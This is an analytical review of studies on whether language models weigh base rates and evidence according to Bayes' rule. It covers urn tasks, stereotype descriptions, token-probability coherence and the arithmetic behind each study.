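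Averaging many answers would remove variation that comes only from the wording, but not this distortion, because every answer includes the pull towards 50%. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates wording noise from lasting inconsistency by asking the same question in three ways. He claims that some current models are inconsistent mostly because of wording, while others remain inconsistent however he asks, and that the models' small overall biases differ in direction. Those differences would be hard to explain if all models had learned the same error from the same human text.

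However, Zhu and Griffiths describe the deviations they found as human-like, which supports the role of noise but not the claim that models err differently from people. *CogBias* (2026) reports the same ranking of four families of bias in all three models it covers, which also counts against a purely accidental explanation.

### What would decide between them

| View | Prior weight *a* | Evidence weight *b* | What should bring the answers closer to Bayes' rule |
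|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Below 1, lowest for descriptions of people | Above 1 for weak evidence, below 1 for strong | Reminders of the relevant rule, or different training |
| Improvement | Approaching 1 | Approaching 1 | Newer models, and room to reason |
| Underreaction | About 1 | Below 1 | A procedure that makes the model update explicitly |
| Noise and wording | Varies with model and wording | Varies with model and wording | Averaging over wordings, and correcting for the pull towards 50% |

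Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of task, including whether the problem states the odds. Mu and colleagues used balls in cages, Wang and colleagues used stories, and Yuan and colleagues used news, so all three could be right about their own problems. The improvement view would be wrong as a general claim if current models calculated correctly with stated odds but still had a low prior weight when reading descriptions. A prior weight near 1 on newly written descriptions, with base rates that conflict with the stereotype, would count against the inheritance view. The Linda problem is now a poor test because its solution is in so many textbooks. An evidence weight of 1 or more on news would count against the underreaction view. Noise would be a poor explanation if the same lean towards the stereotype appeared in every model and wording.

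The results could depend on whether a model may reason before it answers. Mu and colleagues let models write out their reasoning, because users rarely forbid it and because it may improve the answers. Chen and colleagues asked only for a ranking and a confidence level. If reasoning brought the prior weight up to 1 even for descriptions, inheritance would hold only for quick answers. If current models reasoned at length and still neglected the base rate, the improvement view would be hard to defend. If reasoning made the revisions large enough, underreaction would look like a failure to work through the news. A reduction in scatter alone would fit the noise view, but a shift in the average answer beyond what the pull towards 50% can explain would mean that the quick answers were biased. Potash claims that longer reasoning doesn't go with greater consistency, but he compared different amounts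 of reasoning and did not compare reasoning with no reasoning.

The views use different references for the right size of update. Mu and colleagues compute the correct answer from the stated odds, Yuan and colleagues use the crowd's update, and Imran and colleagues use the model's own likelihood ratio. These references can disagree. For example, if a model assigns a report a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles its odds while the crowd quadruples its own, the model's evidence weight is 1 by its own standard and 0.5 by the crowd's. Underreaction measured only against the crowd would therefore be weak support for Yuan and colleagues' explanation, because the model may have updated correctly from a different likelihood ratio than the crowd's.

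Checking a model against its own probabilities can also miss the human error. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) claims that models' conclusions match those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. That counts against base-rate neglect, but a model that exaggerated how well a description fits engineers and then applied Bayes' rule to the exaggerated figure would pass the same test. The biochemical study uses a standard much like the martingale condition, under which a rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next revision. Predictable reversals would count against underreaction, while predictable further moves in the same direction would support it. Unpredictable revisions would best fit the improvement view, though a model that ignored the news altogether would also produce no predictable revisions.

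**A model's stated confidence may differ from its belief.** Yuan and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so neighbouring answers are about ten percentage points apart. A model whose confidence rose from 60% to 65% would have to repeat its earlier answer or overstate the change. Imran and colleagues used token probabilities, but warn that these may not be the beliefs that guide a model's behaviour. In the biochemical study, a second language model estimated the first model's beliefs from its reasoning. If the token probabilities moved by the right amount while the stated numbers barely changed, underreaction would be a reporting error. If both showed the same neglect of the base rate, and the model's decisions did too, it would be much harder to attribute the neglect to the wording of the question or to maintain that the model was already close to Bayesian.

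## Problems in which every probability is stated

When a problem states both the prior and the reliability of the evidence, the right answer can be calculated, so a different reading of the evidence can't explain a wrong answer. Mu and colleagues gave two such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and compared the results with those of people in earlier experiments. These OpenAI models are now several generations old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. But the comparison still shows which errors disappeared first, and that a good score on this kind of problem reveals little about how much weight a model gives to the prior and to the evidence.

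### The two tasks

The first task comes from an experiment that El-Gamal and Grether (1999) ran with 79 students at the University of Wisconsin. Cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B holds three of each. The experimenter chooses a cage by rolling a ten-sided die, and tells the students which numbers mean cage A but not what the die showed. The prior probability of cage A is 30%, 40%, 60% or 70%, depending on the round. The experimenter then draws six balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and the students say which cage they think the balls came from.

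An N is 4/3 times as probable from cage A as from cage B, and a G is 2/3 times as probable. A draw of three N's and three G's therefore has a likelihood ratio of (4/3)³ × (2/3)³, or about 0.70. Each additional N in place of a G doubles the ratio, so it ranges from 0.09 for no N's to 5.6 for six. If the prior for cage A is 70% and the draw has three N's, the posterior odds are 7/3 × 0.70, or about 1.64, a probability of 62%. The right choice is cage A, even though the draw itself is slightly more probable from cage B.

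In the second task, from Holt and Smith (2009), participants report a probability instead of making a choice. One cup has two light balls and one dark, and the other has one light and two dark, so each light ball drawn doubles the odds of the first cup and each dark ball halves them. The 22 participants at the University of Virginia saw up to four balls. Holt and Smith used a lottery to reward honest answers. The participant reports a probability *P*, and then a random number *U* between 0 and 1 is drawn. If *U* is no higher than *P*, she wins the prize only if the balls came from the first cup. If *U* is higher, she wins with probability *U*. Suppose she believes the probability is 70%. If she reports 90% and *U* is 0.8, she has a 70% chance of winning by her own estimate, when an honest report would have given her 80%. If she reports 50% and *U* is 0.6, she has a 60% chance instead of 70%.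 Mu and colleagues kept the lottery in their prompts, with a prize of $1,000, though they doubted that incentives matter to a model.

### Why choices say little about the weights

To estimate the weights, Mu and colleagues used the two-weight formula in logarithms, with two extra terms:

log(judged odds) = *c* + *a* × log(prior odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + random error

The constant *c* allows for a fixed preference for cage A. When participants only choose a cage, the model also needs a rule for turning a judged probability *p* into a choice:

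chance of choosing cage A = 1 / (1 + exp[(1 − 2*p*)/σ])

The parameter σ (sigma) measures how noisy the judge's choices are. She nearly always picks the cage she thinks is more likely when σ is small, but often picks the other one when it is large.

Faint beliefs with little noise are hard to distinguish from firm beliefs with a lot of noise, because they lead to almost the same choices. In the 62% problem above, for example, a judge with *a* = *b* = 0.8 and σ = 0.2 believes the probability is 60% and chooses cage A 73% of the time. A judge with *a* = *b* = 0.008 and σ = 0.002 also chooses cage A 73% of the time, though she believes the probability is only 50.1%. Priors very close to 0 or 100% would distinguish the two judges, but the experiments didn't include any.

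The same problem appears in real data. For 221 students in an earlier California experiment, Mu and colleagues' preferred model gives an evidence weight of 2.38 and a prior weight of 1.86, which suggests that the students favoured the evidence. An alternative model that treats noise differently gives 1.05 and 0.97, which almost exactly matches Bayes' rule. The first model fits better, but both were fitted to the same choices, so I would not rely much on the absolute size of either pair of weights. A stated probability avoids the problem because it gives the judged odds directly and leaves only random error to average out.

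### People leaned both ways

The Wisconsin students fell into three groups. About 32% gave the prior and the evidence similar weight (*a* = 1.40, *b* = 1.48), 24% favoured the prior (*a* = 2.27, *b* = 1.25), and 44% favoured the evidence (*a* = 1.39, *b* = 2.48). Mu and colleagues at one point swap the labels "representativeness" and "conservative" for the last two groups, but the coefficients make clear which is which. The largest group fits their definition of representativeness (*a* < *b*), but it doesn't show base-rate neglect, since its estimated prior weight is above 1.

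In the Holt-Smith task, by contrast, about 55% of participants favoured the prior, and their answers rose too slowly as the right answer rose. The other 45% were right on average but made large random errors. In an online version, 62% gave too much weight to the prior and 38% gave too much to the evidence. A single ball in this task points to the right cup two-thirds of the time. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people start to underweight signals at 64% accuracy, so some underweighting would be expected here.

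### Three generations of models

Mu and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to simulate differences between people. Their main score is efficiency, the judge's chance of picking the right cage divided by a perfect Bayesian's chance. In the Holt-Smith task, they assumed that a judge would pick the first cup whenever she gave it a probability above 50%.

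| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-ball task: efficiency | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Six-ball task: choices that match Bayes' rule | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| Holt-Smith task: efficiency | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Holt-Smith task: choices that match Bayes' rule | 58.1% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 87.4% |
| Holt-Smith task: variation in stated probabilities explained by the right answer | 0.7% | 41.8% | 88.0% | 63.5% |

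A judge can ignore either the die or the balls in the six-ball task and still score high on efficiency. If the four priors are equally common, a perfect Bayesian picks the right cage only 70% of the time, so tossing a coin, which is right half the time, scores 71%. Always picking the cage that fits the balls better, and ignoring the die completely, scores 95%, while going by the die alone scores 92%. The 96.0% for GPT-4 and the 96.5% for humans are therefore compatible with considerable base-rate neglect. GPT-3.5 scored too low for base-rate neglect to be its only problem.

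In the Holt-Smith task, where guessing also scores about 70%, GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing. Mu and colleagues sorted its runs into two groups, and random error in the noisier group was so large that a correct answer of 80% would typically come out between 20% and 98%. In the six-ball task, its choices didn't move consistently towards a cage as the evidence for that cage grew. The two-weight formula can't describe such behaviour, so any weights fitted to GPT-3.5 mean little.

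GPT-4 favoured the prior in the six-ball task and the evidence in the Holt-Smith task. In both tasks, the largest group of people did the opposite. A model that had simply learned human habits of judgment should have leaned the same way as people in each task.

GPT-4o gave the prior and the evidence nearly equal weight in both tasks. Its stated probabilities were close to the right answers, so both weights must have been near 1. Roughly two-fifths of its simulated participants made almost no random error. The rest made modest errors and had higher temperatures on average. Mu and colleagues also ran a limited test of o1, a later model, and found an efficiency close to 100%. Current models are unlikely to do worse on these problems, given how quickly the errors shrank.

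### What went wrong in the written answers

The models wrote out their reasoning, so Mu and colleagues could look for the step where each answer went wrong. They had o3-mini, another OpenAI model, grade 500 answers from each model in the six-ball task.

| Error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the prior | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Ignored the balls | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Miscalculated the likelihood | 70.0% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
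| Miscalculated the posterior | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Chose against its own reasoning | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Final choice disagreed with Bayes' rule | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

Most of the GPT-3.5 answers gave the prior no weight, which is the extreme version of the human error, and they often made other mistakes as well. One answer that ignored the die compared probabilities of 8/729 for cage A and 1/64 for cage B, wrongly judged the first to be larger, and chose cage A. The balls favoured cage B, and so did the die, which gave cage A a prior probability of only 30%.

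GPT-4 almost always took the prior into account but got the likelihood wrong in two-thirds of its answers. These errors could explain why it favoured the prior in this task. If the likelihood it calculates bears little relation to the true one, its final choices will follow the prior more closely than the evidence, even if the model gives the two equal weight. The errors don't explain why GPT-4 leaned towards the evidence in the Holt-Smith task.

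GPT-4o's remaining errors include one with no obvious human counterpart, in which the model calculated a posterior as an exact fraction and then misjudged its size. In one answer it gave cage A a probability of 2,612,736/4,200,459, which is about 62%, and then chose cage B. In a sample of 50 answers, it made this mistake in 7 of the 17 that left the posterior as a fraction and in none of the 33 that used decimals.

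A human grader checked 50 answers from each model and agreed with o3-mini's grading on how often the models ignored the prior or the evidence. The human was stricter about arithmetic, finding calculation errors in 82% of the GPT-4 answers, compared with 64% in o3-mini's grading. The sharp fall in base-rate neglect therefore looks reliable, but the table probably understates the remaining calculation errors.

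### Are the models judging or calculating?

One objection is that a model can recognise a textbook problem and apply the formula, which shows little about how it weighs evidence when it doesn't recall a formula. GPT-4 and GPT-4o often wrote down Bayes' formula and filled in the numbers, which supports this objection. The human experiments were meant to test whether untrained people are "intuitive Bayesians", and participants were given no hint about the correct method.

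Mu and colleagues ran a partial test, replacing the cages and balls with ponds and fish in 100 problems per model. The share of correct choices went from 63% to 69% for GPT-3.5, from 85% to 83% for GPT-4, and from 94% to 92% for GPT-4o. None of these changes was statistically significant, but with so few problems, GPT-4o's accuracy could have fallen by as much as nine percentage points without the test detecting it. More importantly, the new story kept all the numbers. The test can show that the models hadn't just memorised problems about bingo cages, but a model that recognises the structure of a Bayesian problem would recognise it in either story.

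Forbidding the models to reason would be a better test of their intuitions. Mu and colleagues include prompts in an appendix that do this by asking for only the final answer, but they report no results for them. Their scores therefore measure what the models could work out by reasoning in writing, and can't settle whether the models have human-like intuitions.

A medical study gives the objection some further support. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases in clinical advice. They had each model play 500 clinicians with different backgrounds and gave every clinician two versions of each case, one of them worded to trigger the bias (method described in Petrova, 2025, *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*). GPT-4 was biased in nine of the ten tests. For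 example, it recommended lung cancer surgery 75% of the time when the case quoted survival rates and 12% of the time when the case quoted the equivalent death rates.

The exception was base-rate neglect. Wang and Redelmeier report that GPT-4 corrected for false positives on a viral screening test in 94% of answers to one version of the question and 93% of answers to the other. Of the ten tests of bias, this one most resembles a standard exercise in statistics courses. There is no comparable formula for ignoring how a survival rate is worded. Knowing the method probably helped GPT-4 a lot here, since a model generally free of human biases should have done well on the other nine tests too. The result also doesn't show how much weight GPT-4 gave the prior, because a judge can correct for false positives and still correct too little.

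### Coherence without a formula

Evidence from GPT-5 suggests that newer models are more coherent than people even when the question doesn't look like an exercise. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) used a survey in which Americans judged Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances of winning various states, shortly before the 2020 election. The 78 questions covered both single states and combinations, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 respondents, telling it to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state. They asked for first impressions and showed the model only its seven most recent answers, so that it couldn't check each new answer against all its earlier ones.

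Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, but people broke this rule from the Linda problem in 58.5% of their judgments about such pairs, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. The chance that at least one of two events happens can't be lower than the chance of either, a rule people broke in 57.5% of judgments and GPT-5 in 18.7%. People's errors were also more serious. In 37% of their violations of the first rule, they rated the pair as more probable than both of its parts, compared with 0.5% of GPT-5's violations. For a single state, GPT-5's probabilities for Trump and Biden added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's totals were off by an average of 25 percentage points.

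The election results were probably in GPT-5's training data, but this doesn't seem to explain its consistency. When Imannezhad and colleagues asked 100 of the simulated respondents about the 2028 election, without naming the candidates, the error rates fell to 12.9% and 14.7%.

But a judge who weighs evidence badly can still give coherent probabilities. The two-weight formula produces odds, so anyone who follows it will give probabilities for Trump and Biden that add up to 100%, whatever her weights are. A judge with *a* = 0 would pass this check, just as a Bayesian would. The survey also gave GPT-5 no new evidence to weigh, and Imannezhad and colleagues leave belief updating to future work. Their study isn't a clean test of unaided judgment either, since they left the model's reasoning at its default level, and it may have worked through each question before answering.

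The remaining errors may not be just noise, because runs of GPT-5 that broke one rule more often also broke the other more often. The correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. Imannezhad and colleagues take this to mean that a single process causes both errors in the model, but they concede that the correlation might be misleading because the errors are so rare. Some of the correlation may also come from the questions, since each run covered one of two sets of three states and the choice of set strongly affected both error rates.

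### Telling a model which weights to use

Models can follow the two-weight formula to some extent when told to, but that is different from having particular weights by default. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns historical transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game. A fixed program plays the prosecution and reveals the evidence over three rounds, and a language model plays the court, deciding after each round whether to convict. The task states the weights but not the likelihoods, so the model has to judge from descriptions alone how strong the evidence is, such as a witness's story.

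In one condition, the researchers told the models to give the prior a weight of 1 and the evidence a weight above 1. Compared with an instruction to follow Bayes' rule, this raised first-round convictions from 22% to 40% for GPT-5 and from 12% to 41% for DeepSeek-V3.1 when the most damaging evidence came last. When that evidence came first, GPT-5 barely changed, from 87% to 88%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 56% to 88%. All six models convicted more often in both orders. A higher evidence weight would have this effect as long as even the weaker evidence pointed towards guilt. But so would an instruction that just made the models readier to convict, and conviction rates alone don't show which explanation is right. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't follow the instructions consistently.

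The fitted weights helped the models imitate real judges. Cheng and colleagues estimated weights from the verdicts in 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases, and gave those weights to the models. The stronger models then matched the historical verdicts roughly 5% to 9% more often than when the prompt described the judge as a character. This is evidence that the formula describes the judges usefully, but not that the models would use those weights unprompted.

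Without instructions about updating, the larger models were only roughly Bayesian. Their stated probabilities correlated moderately with an approximate Bayesian calculation, and the smaller models' answers were more scattered. A Bayesian would reach the same third-round verdict whatever the order of the evidence, because the court has heard the same evidence by then. The models did not reliably do so, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues call this a primacy bias, in which early evidence leads the model to discount what comes later. Yet they also report that convictions fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. If the models had discounted the later evidence, convictions should have changed very little. The fall looks more like an overreaction to weak evidence, or a habit of averaging the strength of the evidence instead of adding it up.

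## Descriptions and stereotypes, where the model supplies the likelihoods

Most descriptions of people don't state likelihoods. When a description says that a man likes mathematical puzzles, a human reader or a language model has to estimate what proportion of engineers and what proportion of lawyers share the hobby. The model can overestimate how extreme the likelihood ratio is, or it can estimate the ratio correctly but combine it incorrectly with the prior.

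Suppose that 30% of engineers and 15% of lawyers like such puzzles, and that 30% of the men in a sample are engineers. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a man who likes puzzles has a 46% chance of being an engineer. One model might estimate the likelihoods at 60% and 10%, a ratio of 6, and correctly calculate 72%. Another might give the right likelihoods but also answer 72%. A researcher can distinguish these errors by asking separately for the prior, both likelihoods and the posterior, then using Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior that the model's own numbers imply. If the stated posterior differs from the implied one, the model combined its numbers incorrectly. If its likelihoods differ from the true ones, it misjudged the evidence, but a researcher can only detect this by knowing the true likelihoods.

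### From stated odds to a description

REHEAT, an early test by Wang and colleagues, could not separate these errors. Its 202 questions, 49 taken directly from psychological studies and the rest adapted, cover six mistakes, including base-rate neglect. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2 answered between 15% and 35% correctly. Step-by-step reasoning raised or lowered the scores by at most about four percentage points. The low scores partly reflect strict marking, because some questions require a ranking that counts as correct only if every item is in the right place. The models did worst when the statistical point had to be inferred from the meaning of the words, as in the Linda problem, and better when the question mentioned something like a large sample.

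Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested this pattern with three experiments that give the model less and less information. The first experiment states every number. In one question, 15% of a city's people are tall, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that an attacker was tall. The best models of the time gave the right answer, 41%, in 96% of attempts, and the weakest group did so in 11%. The best models scored lowest, 39%, on a version with a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and says the attacker was short. That low score is probably due to a marking error, because Li and Rui list the answer as 41% again, but it is 23% if the witnesses err independently.

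The second experiment gives the model the base rate but not the likelihoods. It adapts the engineer-lawyer study to a group of 100 professors of computer science and the humanities. The model is told that either 75 or 25 of them are computer scientists, then reads a description of one professor, Jason. The judged odds that Jason is a computer scientist should be nine times as high with 75 computer scientists as with 25, whatever the description. When Jason was described as enjoying coding and mathematical puzzles, GPT-4o answered 78% with 75 computer scientists and 74% with 25, which makes the odds only 1.25 times as high. The table converts these ratios into prior weights. The human figures are averages of the original study and later replications.

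| Judge | Uninformative description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Humans | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Most of the models neglected the base rate more than people did when the description was stereotyped. When it was uninformative, most models used the base rate almost perfectly, while people gave it about half its proper weight. People partly neglect the base rate in both cases, so the models' pattern differs somewhat from the human one. But the uninformative description is of Jason, who is 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. It closely copies Kahneman and Tversky's description of Dick, so the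 models may have reproduced the right answer from textbooks.

An irrelevant cue can also affect a model's choices without affecting the probability it states. Zheng (2026) found that images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but left stated probabilities near the Bayesian value. A study would need to collect both choices and probabilities to detect this effect and distinguish it from an error in belief.

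### What one word changed

Li and Rui originally asked the model to "indicate" a probability. When they changed this to "compute", GPT-4o worked through Bayes' rule step by step, and its answers for the stereotyped computer scientist became 95% and 67%. The odds from these two answers differed about tenfold, close to the correct ninefold difference, so the prior weight was about 1.

We can also use the same answers to calculate how strong GPT-4o judged the evidence to be. The prior odds in the two versions are 3 and 1/3, so multiplying the two judged odds cancels the prior, whatever its weight. The square root of the product is the judged strength of the description. This was about 3.2 with "indicate" in the prompt and 6.2 with "compute". For the typical humanities scholar, the description counted against computer science by a factor of about 3.2 with "indicate" and 4.1 with "compute".

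GPT-4o's original mistake was therefore to ignore the base rate, and there is no sign that it also overweighted the description. If anything, it gave the description more weight when it calculated. Nobody knows how much more common Jason's traits are among computer scientists, so either figure could be too high or too low.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and the required answer format probably encouraged them to reply with just a number. Newer models often reason before answering, so they may behave more like GPT-4o did when it was told to compute. This fits the improvement view, which holds that the errors fade as models get better at calculating, but only for problems that state at least a base rate.

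### When the model has to supply everything

In the third experiment, Li and Rui gave the models neither the base rate nor the likelihoods. They described Adam, a graduate student who loves animals, is curious about plants and enjoys puzzles, and asked five models how likely he was to study agricultural and veterinary science, a field with few students. In separate questions, they asked what share of graduate students were in that field, and how probable the description would be if Adam was in it and if he was not.

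| Model | Prior | Description, if in the field | Description, if not | Posterior by Bayes' rule | Stated posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 81% | 75% | 2.2% | 44% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 77% | 73% | 2.1% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2% | 75% | 71% | 2.1% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 73% | 74% | 4.9% | 71% |
| Mistral Large | 2% | 83% | 72% | 2.3% | 76% |

Taken literally, the models' answers imply that the description was almost worthless as evidence, yet the models raised a 2% chance to 44% or more after reading it. To justify GPT-4o's 44%, the description would have to be nearly 40 times as common among students in the field as among other students. Mistral Large's 76% would need a ratio of about 155. Across the three fields, the models' posteriors correlated at about 0.9 with their ratings of how similar Adam was to a typical student in each field.

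But the stated likelihoods are hard to believe. GPT-4o gave the description a 75% probability for students outside agricultural and veterinary science, and a 15% probability for students outside business administration. The two groups are nearly the same, since GPT-4o put only 2% of students in agricultural and veterinary science and 17% in business administration. Its answers about each field can be combined to give the share of all graduate students who fit the description, which comes out at 75%, 16% or 32% depending on whether the question mentioned agriculture, business or computer science. GPT-4o seems to have rated how well Adam fitted the field in the question, without accounting for the word "not".

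If so, the ratios near 1 are an artefact and don't establish that the description was uninformative. The posteriors still seem too high. A description ten times as common in the field as outside it would justify only 17%. But the experiment can't show how much of the excess comes from exaggerating the evidence and how much from neglecting the prior. The correlations don't settle this either. Li and Rui deliberately chose a description that fitted the rarest field best, so any judge who gave it enough weight would show the same pattern.

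A third possible error is recalling the wrong prior. Li and Rui rewrote the prompt four times, with more emphasis on Bayes' rule each time, and only the last version made GPT-4o calculate step by step. Its answer then fell to 26%. In those calculations it put veterinary students at 10% to 30% of all students, although it gave 2% to 4% when asked for the share alone. Reading about an animal lover had apparently raised its prior, so a model can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still overreact to the description.

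Li and Rui suggest that the habit comes from training on human preferences. Developers often train a reward model to score the answer that people preferred above the one they rejected, and the training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores. Li and Rui argue that this trains a model to rely on distinguishing features and neglect how common each class is. They did not test the idea, and their argument is incomplete because the objective compares answers, not professions. It would reward the use of base rates if people preferred answers that used them. Comparing models before and after this training would test the idea directly.

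### Infinite likelihood ratios

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji also asked for every part separately, in scenarios where the evidence was much clearer. They repeated experiments that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji ran on people in 2019. In the first scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The respondent estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, learns that either the man or the woman recently performed surgery, and estimates again. The respondent also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The second scenario has a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom has spoken to air traffic control. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each gave 420 responses to the first scenario and 840 to the second, and the human samples had 294 and 348 people.

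Both models nearly always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery and that 0% of flight attendants speak to air traffic control. If 30% of doctors perform surgery and no nurses do, the likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 0, which is infinite. In the pilot scenario, 99.0% of GPT-4o's ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, compared with about 24% of people's. People's finite ratios were typically 9 when the man had made the call and 4 when the woman had.

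An infinite likelihood ratio makes the posterior 100% for any prior above zero, and no later evidence can reduce it. That would be a serious fault in a forecaster, but the models' estimate of zero is not clearly an exaggeration, because nurses assist at operations but don't normally perform them. The models were probably closer to the truth than the people, whose average estimate was 16%. The models may also have rounded a small percentage down to zero. If 0.4% of nurses perform surgery, the ratio falls from infinity to 75, and a 30% prior chance that someone is the doctor should rise to 97%.

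The bigger problem is that the test can't measure the prior weight when the likelihood ratios are infinite. Raising the prior odds to any power makes no difference when the evidence is conclusive, so a model that ignored the prior would have the same implied posterior as one that followed Bayes' rule. The close match between the models' answers and their own numbers is therefore very weak evidence against base-rate neglect. Vitali and Banaji also report that both models' answers were consistently below their implied posteriors. When the implied posterior is 100%, any error must be downward, so this shortfall need not mean that the models underreacted.

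The models' answers suggest that they did not treat the evidence as conclusive. GPT-4o's median prior was 90% that the man was the pilot. Its median posterior was 99% for a man who had spoken to air traffic control and 95% for a woman, whereas conclusive evidence should make both 100%. If the likelihood ratio is finite and the same for men and women, the man's posterior odds should be 81 times the woman's, because his prior odds are 9 and hers are 1/9. They were only about 5 times as high, which implies a prior weight of about 0.4. This estimate is fragile because a small change in a probability near 100% is a large change in odds. If GPT-4o's median posterior for the man had been 99.9%, the estimate would have been 0.9.

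Asking for the parts separately also changed the answers. When Claude estimated the likelihoods first, its median prior that the man was the doctor was 71%, and it gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 hospital responses. When it estimated them last, its median prior was 50% and its median posterior was 95%. The 50% may reflect training to avoid guessing from someone's gender more than any belief about how many doctors are men. People's answers depended on the order too, so a stated prior is not always the one a person or model would use.

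In a third task, after the pilot scenario, Vitali and Banaji described someone who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On seven-point scales for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, people's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call the models' low ratings "hypocrisy" in their title because the models had just used gender in their own estimates.

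The charge is weaker than it seems. If no nurses perform surgery, a man and a woman who have both performed it are certainly doctors, and the claim is false. In the hospital scenario, GPT-4o's average estimate of the chance that the person was a doctor was 96% for the man and 95% for the woman, and Claude's were 98% and 99%. Both models could therefore call the claim inaccurate without contradicting their own estimates, although that alone doesn't explain why Claude gave it the lowest possible fairness score every time.

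### Exaggerating real differences between groups

None of these experiments can show whether a model exaggerates a likelihood, because nobody measured how common the traits were. Political opinions are more promising, because surveys record how many of a party's supporters hold each view. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) asks models about the positions of political parties and defines a stereotype as an exaggerated belief. It draws on work by Bordalo and colleagues, who apply the idea behind diagnostic expectations to groups. In their account, a stereotype has a "kernel of truth" because the believer is right about which group has more of a trait, but the believer overestimates the difference.

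The formula is the same as for news, with the other group as the reference. The judged share of a group with some trait is proportional to

true share × (true share / share in the other group)^θ

Suppose that 30% of one party's supporters and 15% of another's want to abolish a tax. With θ = 1, support for abolition gets a score of 0.30 × (0.30 / 0.15) = 0.60 in the first party, and its absence gets 0.70 × (0.70 / 0.85) = 0.58. The judged share of supporters who want abolition is therefore 0.60 / 1.18, or about 51%. The same calculation for the second party gives about 7%. The true likelihood ratio is 2, but the judged ratio is about 7.5 because the judged share is too high in the first party and too low in the second.

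A model with these beliefs could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still overreact on learning that someone wants to abolish the tax. Starting from 50%, it would put the probability that the person supports the first party at 88% instead of 67%. Only a comparison with a survey would reveal the error, so the method complements the Jason experiment.

However, a stereotype may not contain a kernel of truth. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* points out that some stereotypes come from propaganda or misinformation. A model that learned one of these would be wrong about the direction of the difference, and no positive value of θ could describe its error. A model could also understate real differences, for instance if its training discouraged generalizations about groups.

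### Coherence is not the same as the right weight

Imran and colleagues tested the combining step on a larger scale, using token probabilities. In one of their ten categories, the prompt is a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers", followed by "My favourite author is". They measured how much the first sentence changed the model's odds between two authors, such as Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. They also measured the probability the model gave the first sentence after each author's name. The ratio of these two probabilities is the model's own likelihood ratio. The full test has 6,460 such comparisons.

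Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the log of the likelihood ratio and the change in the model's log odds. It rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Across all the models they tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. Larger models' updates therefore tended to track the likelihood ratio more closely, but the coefficient does not show whether those updates were the right size.

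A correlation doesn't depend on scale. If a model doubled every log likelihood ratio, so that it treated a ratio of 8 as 64, all its updates would still lie on a straight line and the coefficient would be 1. It would also be 1 for a model that halved them. The slope of the line does depend on scale. In terms of the two weights,

change in log odds = (*a* − 1) × log(prior odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio)

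When *a* = 1, the slope is the evidence weight *b*. When *a* is below 1 and the priors are unrelated to the evidence, base-rate neglect only scatters the points around the line. This lowers the coefficient just as random error would, so a coefficient of 0.74 could reflect noise, base-rate neglect or both. Including the prior odds in the regression could separate the two.

The slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 for the ten models that Imran and colleagues list in detail. At a slope of 0.48, a likelihood ratio of 8 has the effect of a ratio of about 2.7. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports the slope alongside the coefficient for the same kind of test in games.

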